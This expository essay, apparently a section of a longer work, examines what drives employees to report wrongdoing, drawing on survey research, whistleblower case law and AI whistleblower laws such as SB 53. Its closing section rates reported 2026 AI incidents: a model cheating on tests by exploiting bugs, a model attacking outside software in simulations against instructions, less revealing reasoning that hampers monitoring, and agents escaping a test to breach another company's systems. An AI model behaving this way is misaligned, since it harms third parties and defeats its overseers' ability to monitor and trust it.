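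Treating clarity, severity and evidence as independent can cause larger errors. Suppose half of all observers find a matter clear enough, half find it serious enough and half think they could prove it. If these judgments are unrelated, only 12.5% of observers make all three. If the same people make all three, the figure is 50%. The second case is more realistic when one experienced technician both recognizes the danger and knows where to find the log that would prove it.

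Severity can also be linked to e, and sometimes e is lower for more severe problems. In Ercole's model, a colleague who supports a report has to give evidence, which invites questions about her own conduct. The more people a problem involves, the more of them have reason to keep quiet, even if they believe the report. A hospital-wide failure may therefore be far more important to correct than one doctor's mistake, but harder to get anyone to confirm. Ercole assumes that this pattern doesn't hold at the extremes, where managers always uphold reports of catastrophic, easily verified violations and always dismiss reports of trivial ones.

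Futility is the easiest factor to overlook, because e depends on the people who receive the report, and a description of the sign contains no information about them. The starting rates already reflect the average federal employee's hope that reporting would help, so a forecaster needs to adjust only if the workplace is better or worse than average. Legal protection isn't a reliable guide to how a workplace compares, because in Ercole's model it can lead more people to report without managers upholding more reports.

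The chance that a report works can also fall over time. Ercole describes managers who come and go quickly and inherit files full of complaints marked "unsubstantiated", without knowing which ones anyone investigated. Each record makes the next manager a little less inclined to believe a report. A forecaster can ask the technicians what happened the last time someone raised a similar problem. If they say the manager thanked that person and did nothing, the estimate for the flat chlorine readings should probably be well below 23%.

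## Correcting for the gap between stated intention and action

The forecast for the chlorine readings started from what federal employees said they had done. Most studies of reporting ask people what they would do, so a forecaster who uses one must decide how much to trust the answers. Two surveys by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board show why this is hard, because their results seem to conflict on what stops people from reporting.

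In 2010 the Board asked everyone in its survey what would affect their decision if they observed wrongdoing "tomorrow". The most common concern was whether they had sufficient proof (74%), followed by concerns that the matter might not be serious enough (58%) and that it might not amount to wrongdoing (58%), and the belief that nothing would be done to stop it (54%). The top three concerns correspond closely to evidence strength, severity and clarity.

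In 1992 the Board had asked observers who stayed silent why they hadn't reported. Of these observers, 59% thought nothing would be done and 33% feared retaliation. Only 15% said they lacked evidence, and 6% thought the activity wasn't serious enough. On their own, these answers might lead a reader to ignore the three properties, although the 2010 answers alone would lead the same reader to conclude that the properties matter more than anything else.

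### Why the two surveys differ

The difference in who answered the surveys probably matters more than the 18 years between them or Congress strengthening the whistleblower law in 1994. Nearly nine in ten of the 2010 respondents had observed no wrongdoing in the past year, while the reasons given in 1992 came from about a thousand people who had seen wrongdoing and not reported it.

The question format also changed: in 1992 employees who had seen wrongdoing but not reported it ticked their reasons on a list, while in 2010 respondents rated 21 concerns one by one. The Board counted a concern in 2010 if respondents said it would affect their decision to report to "some" or a "great" extent. Eight concerns appear in both surveys in similar words.

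| Concern | Silent observers, 1992 | All respondents, 2010 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough proof | 15% | 74% | +59 |
| Not serious enough | 6% | 58% | +52 |
| Nothing could be done | 10% | 41% | +31 |
| Getting someone in trouble | 10% | 33% | +23 |
| Someone else had reported it | 12% | 34% | +22 |
| Not knowing whom to tell | 14% | 33% | +19 |
| Retaliation | 33% | 39% | +6 |
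| Nothing would be done | 59% | 54% | −5 |

Respondents can more easily say that a concern would matter to some extent than name it as a reason for what they did, so the new format probably raised most of the 2010 figures. That could explain increases of 20 or 30 points, but the figures for proof and seriousness rose by more than 50.

Another difference is that the 2010 question was about what a person would consider when deciding whether to report, while the 1992 question was about what stopped her from reporting. An employee who asks herself whether she has enough proof may find that she does, and report. She would count toward the 74% in 2010, but she would not have been asked the 1992 question, which was only for people who had stayed silent.

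### Three explanations for what remains

People may misjudge their own motives. An employee who imagines some future wrongdoing has no particular boss or colleague in mind, so she thinks about the facts of the case. When real wrongdoing happens, she may find the facts clear enough but worry about her manager.

It is also possible that the 1992 observers were already convinced that the wrongdoing was real and serious. As with the contractor's high prices, employees who had only heard a rumor, or weren't sure the activity was wrong, dropped out before they could be asked about their reasons.

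This could produce a very large gap. Suppose 100 employees see a doubtful sign of wrongdoing and say nothing, 66 because they doubt the proof or the seriousness and 34 for other reasons. If 60 of the doubters answer on the survey that they observed no wrongdoing, only 40 silent observers will be counted. Six of those 40, or 15%, will mention their doubts, compared with a true share of 66%.

Finally, people may justify their silence afterwards. Saying that nothing would have been done lets them blame managers, which is more comfortable than admitting they were afraid. Lack of evidence is also a respectable excuse, but few observers used it.

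The questionnaire's design guarantees that some doubters dropped out, though we can't tell how many. The other two explanations need evidence about how people's stated concerns relate to what they do.

### What predicted reports in the 2010 survey

The 2010 survey provides some of that evidence, because observers told the Board both what they had done about real wrongdoing and how likely they would be to report it in future. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, grouped the answers to dozens of questions into 14 factors and used all 14 together to predict each outcome. Their "Doubts" factor averages the three concerns about proof, seriousness and whether the event amounts to wrongdoing, on a scale from 1 to 4.

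| Factor | Relationship with stated likelihood of reporting | Change in the odds of an actual report for each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts | None detected | 17% lower |
| Fear of reprisal | Negative | None detected |
| Importance of being protected or anonymous | None detected | 15% lower |
| Loyalty to coworkers and the organization | Negative | 12% lower |
| Concern for others | Positive | 32% higher |

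Doubts had no detectable link with what observers said they would do, but they predicted silence about real wrongdoing. The effect is moderate. For an observer who would otherwise have a 50% chance of reporting, one extra point on the scale lowers the chance to about 45%, and moving from the bottom of the scale to the top lowers it to about 37%.

Dungan and colleagues found that doubts predicted silence and fear did not. We would expect the opposite if people who talk about proof were really kept quiet by fear. Doubts predicted silence even among people who had already called the activity illegal or wasteful, which makes it more likely that the 1992 reasons understate the role of doubt.

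This finding calls for caution, however, because the survey measured doubts after observers had decided whether to report. Someone who kept quiet may have stressed the importance of proof to justify their silence. Dungan and colleagues raised this objection to their own findings on loyalty and concern for others, and it applies equally to doubts.

The result for fear is also less clear than it looks. Observers who cared more about protection and anonymity were less likely to report, and people presumably want protection because they are afraid. Since both factors were in the same analysis, the effect of fear may have appeared as an effect of concern for protection and anonymity.

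The analysis also measures differences between people. If every employee needed good proof before reporting, concern about proof would strongly affect reporting but wouldn't predict who reports, because it wouldn't vary. The Doubts factor measures a person's general tendency to worry about such things, not the strength of the evidence in the case they saw. People who worried about proof tended to worry about seriousness too, so the factor can't show which of the three properties keeps people quiet.

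In a second study, Dungan and colleagues surveyed 150 American workers online. This time the participants answered questions about the 14 factors before they knew the study was about whistleblowing. Only loyalty and concern for others significantly predicted their stated willingness to report. Yet when asked which factors would matter most to people in their organization, participants ranked protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and fairness highest, with concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh.

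This finding supports the idea that people misjudge what drives reporting, but the sample was too small to detect modest effects and the outcome was again only an intention. It is mainly a reason not to treat a ranking like the 2010 one as a ranking of causes. The Board came close to doing this when it concluded from such answers that personal consequences weren't the most important factor in employees' decisions.

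### Suspected fraud in three countries

Oelrich (2021) compared real and imagined decisions more directly in *Intention without action*. He surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia and asked whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, where they worked. Almost one in five had, and he asked them whether they had reported it. The rest imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

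Oelrich scored a real report as 5 and silence as 1. The 233 people who had faced a real decision and answered the question averaged 2.70, so about 43% of them reported. The 935 who imagined a decision averaged 3.35. If we read the five answers as chances of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, that average predicts a reporting rate of about 59%.

People may therefore overestimate their willingness to report by roughly 16 points, although ambiguity may account for part of the gap. The two groups were similar in age, gender and position, but those with a real case had suspected a crime, while the others imagined observing one. The real cases were presumably more ambiguous. Most vignettes differ from real cases in this way, because the researcher tells readers what happened, while real employees have to work it out.

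To explain the gap, Oelrich draws on Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, which holds that people fail to act on their intentions when they misjudge how hard the action will be. He expected the effects of fear and of company compliance programs to differ between real and imagined decisions, and found stronger evidence for fear. In his main analysis, each extra point of fear lowered the reporting score by 0.32 in real cases and by 0.08 in imagined ones, a significant difference.

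Part of this apparent fourfold difference comes from the scoring. Real decisions could score only 1 or 5, so their scores were more spread out than the ratings. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of its scores (1.98 for real decisions, 1.14 for ratings) gives about 0.16 and 0.07, so fear still had roughly twice the effect in real cases. When Oelrich instead reduced the ratings to yes or no, whether the difference was significant depended on which of the less certain answers he left out.

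This seems to conflict with the federal data, in which fear predicted intentions but not actual reports. One likely reason is that Oelrich measured something broader. He asked whether people worried about consequences at work, whether they doubted that their identity would stay confidential, and whether they feared that nobody would investigate thoroughly. The last question is about futility, the most common reason for silence in 1992. He also asked about people's fears in the case they had seen, whereas the federal survey asked about a case that might come up tomorrow.

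These differences leave the effect of fear unsettled. A vignette may not capture all of it, especially if readers have never seen how their company treats someone who reports. Oelrich did not test whether severity or strength of evidence matters more in real cases than in imagined ones.

### Twenty-six samples together

The broadest comparison is *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), a meta-analysis combining 193 correlations from 26 samples with a total of 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to intentions to report than to actual reporting. Severity is a characteristic of the wrongdoing, so this is a reason to expect vignettes to exaggerate how well it predicts actual reporting.

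In Oelrich's summary of the meta-analysis, the results for gender and length of service also differed between intentions and actions, with women and longer-serving employees more likely to have actually reported. Older people stated stronger intentions, but too few studies measured action to make the same comparison for age. In Oelrich's own survey, which covered both, older employees were more willing to report an imagined fraud, but age made no detectable difference to what people did about a real one.

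Severity can correlate less strongly with action than with intention and still have as large an effect on the reporting rate. Studies of intention usually measure willingness on a graded scale, while studies of action record only whether someone reported, which by itself weakens the correlation. For example, if severity has a correlation of 0.40 with willingness on a bell-shaped scale, the correlation falls to about 0.32 when researchers record only whether each person is above or below the median. Real decisions also depend on things that a vignette leaves out, such as a mortgage or a trusted boss. These make individual decisions harder to predict but don't necessarily reduce the average effect of severity.

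The meta-analysis also compared studies with different designs, and for several predictors it had data on only intentions or only actions. It is good evidence that intentions and actions have somewhat different predictors, but it doesn't show how much to shrink a vignette result.

### How far action falls short

The federal surveys provide another check on the overall gap. In 1992, excluding those who didn't know, 69% of employees said they would be somewhat or very likely to report their immediate supervisor and 92% said the same about a contractor, with other types of wrongdoer in between. But only 50% of employees who had seen wrongdoing had reported it.

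The Board published no comparable reporting rate for 2010, but the counts in Dungan and colleagues give a rough one. Of the 3,677 observers who answered, 1,764 (48%) told someone who could act. This may be slightly low because it counts anyone who told only an unlisted "other" person as not reporting. In the same survey, 67% said they would probably report their supervisor and 85% said they would probably report a contractor.

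Some of this gap comes from counting everyone who answered "somewhat likely" as certain to report. If "very likely" means a 90% chance, "somewhat likely" 65%, "somewhat unlikely" 35% and "very unlikely" 10%, we would expect about 60% of the 1992 respondents to report a supervisor and 78% to report a contractor. The assumed chances are guesses, but they show that people could have answered sincerely and still reported much less often than the headline figures suggest.

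In these comparisons, the rate of actual reporting was about 0.5 to 0.8 times the rate of stated intention. The gap can be wider. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange in which only 9.4% of people blew the whistle when given the chance. The survey figures for action are all self-reported, so the gap would look smaller than it is if some people claimed reports they never made.

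### Adjusting a vignette result

The correction depends on where a figure comes from. The estimate of 23% to 31% for the chlorine readings needs no correction, because it started from what observers said they had done. The panel of technicians judged only whether the readings looked dangerous and didn't say what they would do about them.

If the only figure available is for stated intentions, the forecaster should lower it. Suppose 80% of technicians say they would report a switched-off alarm. Multiplying by 0.5 to 0.8 gives a reasonable first range of 40% to 64%. The range should be lower if reporting would be harder than readers of the vignette realize, or if the signs of wrongdoing would be less clear in practice than in the vignette. A technician who has watched a colleague make a report probably has a more realistic idea of what she would do, so her answer may need less adjustment.

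Vignettes are more useful for comparing two versions of a case than for predicting how often employees will report. Suppose that 80% of respondents say they would report a silent alarm when the tank holds chlorine, and 60% when it holds salt water. Suppose also that records from similar plants show that employees report minor violations 30% of the time. A forecaster can start from 30% and use the vignette only to estimate how much the chlorine raises the reporting rate.

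Even this gives more than one answer. The stated rate is a third higher for chlorine, which would raise the 30% figure to 40%. But the odds of reporting are about 2.7 times as high (4 to 1 against 1.5 to 1), and applying that ratio would raise it to 53%. The first method can understate the difference when nearly everyone says they would report, since stated rates can't go above 100%. If severity affects action less than intention, the true figure could be below 40%. A range of 30% to 53% reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure.

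There is less reason to assume that weak evidence and ambiguity have smaller effects on actual reporting than on stated intentions. In the federal data, doubts predicted actual reports but not intentions, so a vignette might understate how often doubts keep people from reporting. But those doubts were general worries, not doubts about the evidence in a particular case, so the finding doesn't justify enlarging the estimated effect. The best course is to leave the estimated effect of doubt unchanged and widen the range around it.

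To calculate a precise correction factor, researchers would have to ask employees what they would do, wait for real incidents, find out who saw them, and then check who reported them. None of the studies here followed the same people from a stated intention to a later decision.

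## Checking what the law requires an employee to believe

In the 2010 federal survey, 74% of employees said that concern about having sufficient proof would affect whether they reported wrongdoing. Whistleblower law usually requires less than proof. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Merit System Principle 9* explains that under the federal standard, employees need only "reasonably believe" that their information is evidence of one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The restriction to listed kinds may be a problem for an employee with a worrying AI evaluation, who may have seen a danger that breaks no rule.

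### What a disinterested observer could conclude

The leading case on reasonable belief began in 1992 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. John White, who negotiated agreements with the colleges that taught there, complained that new quality standards for those colleges were too burdensome and would seriously reduce the courses they offered. His supervisor moved him to another job for 120 days. White argued that the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protected him because he had disclosed gross mismanagement.

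The Board agreed, holding that White's belief was reasonable because he knew the program well and colleagues in similar positions shared his view. In *Lachance v. White* (1999), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which reviews the Board's decisions, rejected that test. The court asked whether a disinterested observer could reasonably conclude that there was gross mismanagement, given the essential facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out. The Board could consider what White's colleagues thought, but it also had to examine the standards themselves.

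The Department of Justice's brief *White v. Lachance*, which defended this ruling before the Supreme Court, compares it to the rules for police searches. Even if several officers share a suspicion, they don't have grounds for a search unless the facts support that suspicion. By the same reasoning, an employee's belief doesn't become unreasonable just because two of her colleagues disagree with it.

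The test requires much less than proof. It is met if the observer could reasonably reach the conclusion from what the employee could have known at the time. But a sincere belief alone isn't enough. For a claim of gross mismanagement, the agency's error has to be beyond reasonable debate. According to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010), White lost in 2004 because reasonable people could debate the merits of the program he had criticized.

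### When a danger is specific enough

The Federal Circuit decided in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) that the same rule does not apply to dangers. If it did, it would exclude most disputed test results. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, lost her job after she told a reporter and a congressional staffer how a tight budget would affect her force. The Board treated her statements as a debatable disagreement about policy. The court held that the Board had used the wrong test, because the law separately protects disclosures of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and a debatable policy can still create such a danger.

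Whether a danger is specific depends on how likely and how soon the harm is, and whether it is substantial depends on how severe the harm would be. The court wrote that a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify. It also repeated two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency does too little for the environment is not protected, but a nuclear engineer who says a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is.

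In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Federal Circuit found Richard Herman's warning too speculative. Herman was the chief psychologist at a federal prison camp in Florida that had no suicide-watch room and used one at a nearby hospital under an informal agreement. In 1997 he urged the camp to put the agreement in writing or build its own room, and the prison service later transferred him. He argued that a suicidal prisoner might be in danger if someone "dropped the ball". The judges found this danger neither substantial nor specific, because a room was available and Herman had no complaint about the room itself.

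Other cases show how hard it is to predict which dangers will count as specific. According to the Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees*, an employee who disclosed that a machine for finding explosives in luggage failed 10% of the time had disclosed a specific danger. An employee who disclosed that guards were carrying six shotgun shells instead of 25 had not, because the guards would be in danger only if somebody attacked them. A faulty detector also does harm only if somebody brings a bomb, but the Board reasoned that a bomb on an airliner would be catastrophic and that the government's extensive screening showed how likely and imminent the threat might be.

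An employee who warns of a severe harm isn't always protected if the likelihood of that harm is doubtful. In a 2017 case that a later decision cites alongside *Herman*, an employee had warned that the government was losing some of its ability to detect nuclear blasts in space. He got no protection because he hadn't shown that harm to public safety was more than a possibility at some undefined time. So the courts treat likelihood at least partly as a minimum requirement, whereas the reporting rule discussed earlier would let a grave enough harm compensate for a small chance.

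Chambers eventually won. In 2010 the court found that she had disclosed a specific danger when she said that accidents had increased on a parkway because two officers were patrolling it instead of the recommended four. The Board ordered a remedy in 2011, seven years after she lost her job. The accidents had already happened, which probably helped her, but people who warn early rarely have that kind of evidence.

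The Board also points out that, oddly, these rules can protect an employee who reports a fairly minor breach of a regulation even if it endangers nobody, while an employee who reports a physical danger that no regulation covers may be protected only if the danger is imminent.

### A disputed result and no broken rule

The federal act covers government employees, so people at AI companies must rely on other laws. An invented case may help compare them. Lena tests models for dangerous capabilities at a large AI company in California. In her latest evaluation, outside biologists judge that the model gave expert-level help toward making a dangerous virus in 6 of 40 attempts. One colleague thinks the biologists graded too generously. Another thinks anyone could find the same advice in published papers. The company has broken no law and has followed its own safety policy. It plans to release the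 model in three weeks, and Lena thinks people could die if it does.

If Lena did this work for the government, she would lose a claim of gross mismanagement, because her colleagues' objections show that the decision to release is debatable. Her claim of a specific danger would be stronger. Like the luggage employee, she has a measured rate, a particular machine and a catastrophic possible outcome, and the release is three weeks away. A skeptical judge could reply that nobody will die unless someone with a laboratory decides to use the advice and succeeds, and that the rate of 6 out of 40 doesn't show how likely either is.

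### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and its employee protections took effect in January 2026. The law forbids frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, from retaliating against certain employees who report certain risks.

Lena is probably a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who makes the model run faster and comes across Lena's result in a shared folder is probably not covered. Neither is a contractor on Lena's team, because amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion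 of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), Lena also needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company has violated the part of SB 53 that regulates developers, or that its activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company hasn't violated that part of SB 53.

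A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
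- evade the control of its developer or user.

Lena's result fits the first item, and a virus could hurt more than 50 people. If the biologists graded generously, as her colleagues suggest, her evidence is weaker, but she may still have reasonable cause. Their objection about published papers could defeat her claim entirely, because the law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. She would do well to check whether the papers contain the advice before she reports.

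It is also unclear how courts will read the phrase "specific and substantial danger". According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version protected an employee with reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose a critical risk". The final version has almost the same words as the federal act. If California judges read them as the Federal Circuit does, Lena will have to show that harm is fairly likely and fairly near, as well as that the risk is catastrophic. She would have a decent case but could lose.

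The protection also depends on whom she tells. It covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or colleagues without that authority, although employees who are unsure often ask a colleague first.

Large developers, which MultiState (2025) describes as those with revenue of at least $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who report through it monthly updates on the investigation. Employees can use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that there is a danger, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. But the clause against retaliation still requires reasonable cause, so an employee whose belief is honest but poorly founded can use the channel, with only her anonymity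 to protect her from retaliation.

If Lena has met these conditions and the company fires her, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. This helps employees a good deal, because retaliation is hard to prove from outside.

### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report infringements of the Act. It also gives people a right to complain about them to a market surveillance authority, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

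Suppose Lena worked in the company's Paris office. The European standard of belief is no harder to meet than the American one, but she would have to believe there was a breach, and she has only seen a danger. Her best argument would be that the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. If the company released the model without looking into her result, she could have reasonable grounds to suspect that it had breached this duty. While the company is still considering the result, she probably has nothing to report that the directive covers.

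### The proposed federal act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It was still pending in autumn 2026, after he tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, including both the engineer with the shared folder and the contractor on Lena's team.

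Under the bill, employees would have to reasonably believe that they were reporting a security vulnerability or an "AI violation". The vulnerabilities are mostly weaknesses that could let outsiders steal the technology. An AI violation is a breach of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. Lena can't point to such a failure until the company has had a chance to respond. The bill would therefore protect her more clearly after a bad decision than before it, when a warning is most useful.

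The table assumes that Lena and the others report the result to an authority that the law in question recognizes.

| Who reports, and when | SB 53 | EU directive | US bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, before the company decides | Unclear, decent case | Probably no protection | Probably no protection |
| Lena, after it releases the model without looking into the result | Unclear, decent case | Unclear | Unclear, better case |
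| Engineer on another team, after the release | Probably no protection | Unclear | Unclear, better case |
| Contractor on Lena's team, after the release | No protection | Unclear | Unclear, better case |

If the company had clearly broken SB 53's rules for developers, even the engineer on the other team could rely on an older California law that protects employees who report legal violations.

Congress could also change the law described in the California column. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 that would add whistleblower protections but override state laws on model development for three years. Whether the bill would override SB 53's rules on retaliation could depend on its final wording.

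### How sure should an employee have to be?

Lena's position is uncertain mainly because she is reporting a risk and not a violation. In a report requested by Governor Gavin Newsom and published three months before SB 53 became law, Bommasani and colleagues observe that many whistleblower laws focus on violations of law. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk and break no law. They suggest that legislators consider covering a broader range of activities, and they borrow the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made a similar complaint in a 2024 open letter, saying that the risks they feared weren't yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

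The case for a low standard is that early warnings are almost always uncertain, so many reports would come too late if employees had to wait for proof of danger. The earlier reporting rule shows how much the standard can matter. With C = 3, F = 4 and eB = 10, an observer needs to be 50% sure before reporting is worthwhile. Suppose that legal protection halves both C and F.

- If the law protects every reasonable report, C falls to 1.5 and F to 2, and the threshold falls to 3.5/12, or about 29%.
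- If it protects only reports that prove correct, she gains 8.5 when the danger is real but still loses the full 7 when it isn't. The threshold is then 7/15.5, or about 45%.

Protecting only correct reports does little for someone who is unsure, because she mostly fears what will happen if she is wrong.

The case for a higher standard is that protection also has drawbacks. In the game that Mechtenberg and colleagues ran, protection roughly tripled false reports and made prosecutors less willing to investigate. A test of reasonable belief excludes deliberate lies in principle, but a court can't always tell a lie from a mistake. The Department of Justice argued that White's test would have protected any complaint of mismanagement that an employee and his colleagues believed, whether or not their belief was reasonable. Under that rule, an AI company might find it very hard to remove someone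 who opposed every release.

Reports can also reveal secrets. Lena's evaluation record contains the advice about the virus, which could be dangerous if it became public, and a rival company might learn from the rest. This is a good reason to restrict who receives a report, but a much weaker reason to demand more certainty from the person who makes it. Even a correct report could spread the dangerous advice if it appeared in a newspaper, while a mistaken one sent to an official who can keep a secret may take some hours to investigate. Bommasani and colleagues likewise think that a clear reporting process can help protect trade secrets and prevent misuse.

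So a low standard for reports to managers and regulators, with a stricter one for reports to the public, seems better than a single high standard. SB 53 partly follows this approach. Its weakness is the word "specific", because an evaluation can show what a model can do but rarely how likely anyone is to misuse it, or when. The nuclear engineer in the Senate's example didn't have to say when the reactor would overheat. Lena is more like him than like the critic at the Environmental Protection Agency, because she has found a particular fault in a particular system. Judges who followed the engineer example could protect her under the existing wording.

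### Whether employees know the standard

None of the studies described so far tested whether employees know what the law requires them to believe, or whether learning it changes what they do. Protection increased reporting in Mechtenberg and colleagues' laboratory game, but the game's simple rule is much easier to understand than a phrase like "substantial and specific danger".

The indirect evidence suggests that many employees misjudge the standard. The 74% who were concerned about sufficient proof may partly have been thinking of what would convince a manager, but some probably also believed that the law required proof. People legally required to report suspected child abuse disagree about what makes a suspicion reasonable, even though they have more reason than most employees to know their legal duty.

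SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, for example in writing once a year. Researchers could test whether the notices change employees' understanding of the law by asking them, just before and just after a notice, whether the law would protect someone in Lena's position.

A forecast should depend more on what the observer thinks the law says than on what a lawyer would say. If Lena sees only a 50% chance that the law covers her, the expected losses in the example are 2.25 and 3, and her threshold is about 40% instead of 29%, so her doubt removes roughly half the law's benefit. A forecaster who knows nothing about the observer's legal knowledge should probably assume similar doubt, since even the Board, which regularly decides these cases, applied the wrong test to White and then to Chambers.

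## Rating AI evaluation results by clarity, severity and evidence

Lena's virus test is fictional, but real AI companies faced many worrying results in 2026. Five are now public, and they differ considerably in how clear, serious and well documented they are. All five concern models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so they don't represent the whole industry. The main models are GPT-5.6 Sol and its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

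### Five signs from 2026

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure Sol's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task ruled out. METR estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. Based partly on other test scores, METR thought that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research.

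On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability defined in its published safety policy. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a general goal. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached this level.

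Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and no real system was at risk.

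Companies look for misbehavior partly by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehavior than Sol's. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there. It followed instructions to write its reasoning in a particular way in 61% of medium-length samples, compared with 16% for Sol.

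The last sign is a real break-in in July, when OpenAI agents, which are models that carry out many steps without supervision, escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about this until a week later. The models involved included Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

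The ratings below are judgments, based on the public documents, of how a typical engineer at the company would have seen each sign at the time. Asking twenty such engineers would be better.

| Sign | Clarity | Severity | Evidence strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol's time horizon | Low: fast progress isn't wrongdoing, and METR saw no great leap | Low to medium: METR put Sol below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement | Low for the estimate, high for the cheating |
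| Critical cyber capability in Astra | Medium: there is a written definition, but OpenAI thinks its safeguards make release acceptable | High: attacks on well-protected systems could do great damage | Low in August, high in September |
| Astra's attacks in simulations | Medium: the same acts would be plainly wrong on real systems | High, if Astra would do the same outside a simulation | High for what happened in the test |
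| Astra's less revealing reasoning | Low: it makes danger harder to notice but harms nobody by itself | Medium now, higher for more capable models | Fairly high, though much of it comes from tests that told Astra to avoid detection |
| Breach of Hugging Face | High: agents broke into another company's systems | High: the victim was real | High, once OpenAI knew |

The definition of Critical cyber capability and the possible harm were the same in September as in August, but the evidence was stronger. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. An engineer who wanted to object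 on August 7 would have had only preliminary scores to show.

Later evidence from outside the company supports OpenAI's decision. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol always failed. But AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The result is good evidence that Astra is far more capable than Sol, but it doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-protected company.

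AISI has transcripts of Astra's simulated attacks, so an employee could easily prove what the model did. She would have much more trouble proving that it would do the same on the real internet.

The breach of Hugging Face is the clearest of the five, but an engineer could be sure something terrible had happened without thinking any colleague had done wrong. She might see it as an accident, or blame whoever decided the test was secure enough.

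### A bad result and bad conduct

A worrying evaluation result is a fact about a model, so how the company responds to it is much closer to the wrongdoing that most research on reporting has studied. Hiding a result is like hiding a failed safety inspection, and misstating one can be a kind of fraud. A company that breaks a published safety commitment breaks its own rule.

Lena's colleagues can reasonably disagree about whether expert-level help in 6 of 40 attempts is alarming. If her manager changes the figure to 1 of 40 in the report for regulators, her colleagues have much less reason to disagree about whether that is wrong. Theranos did something similar with the results of its syphilis test.

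Published commitments can make it clear that conduct is wrong even when the danger is uncertain. On August 7, OpenAI said that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. If an engineer discovered a week later that some of this work was still running, she could compare the computer logs with the company's public promise without having to judge whether Astra was dangerous. She might also have a stronger claim to legal protection than someone who had only seen a test score.

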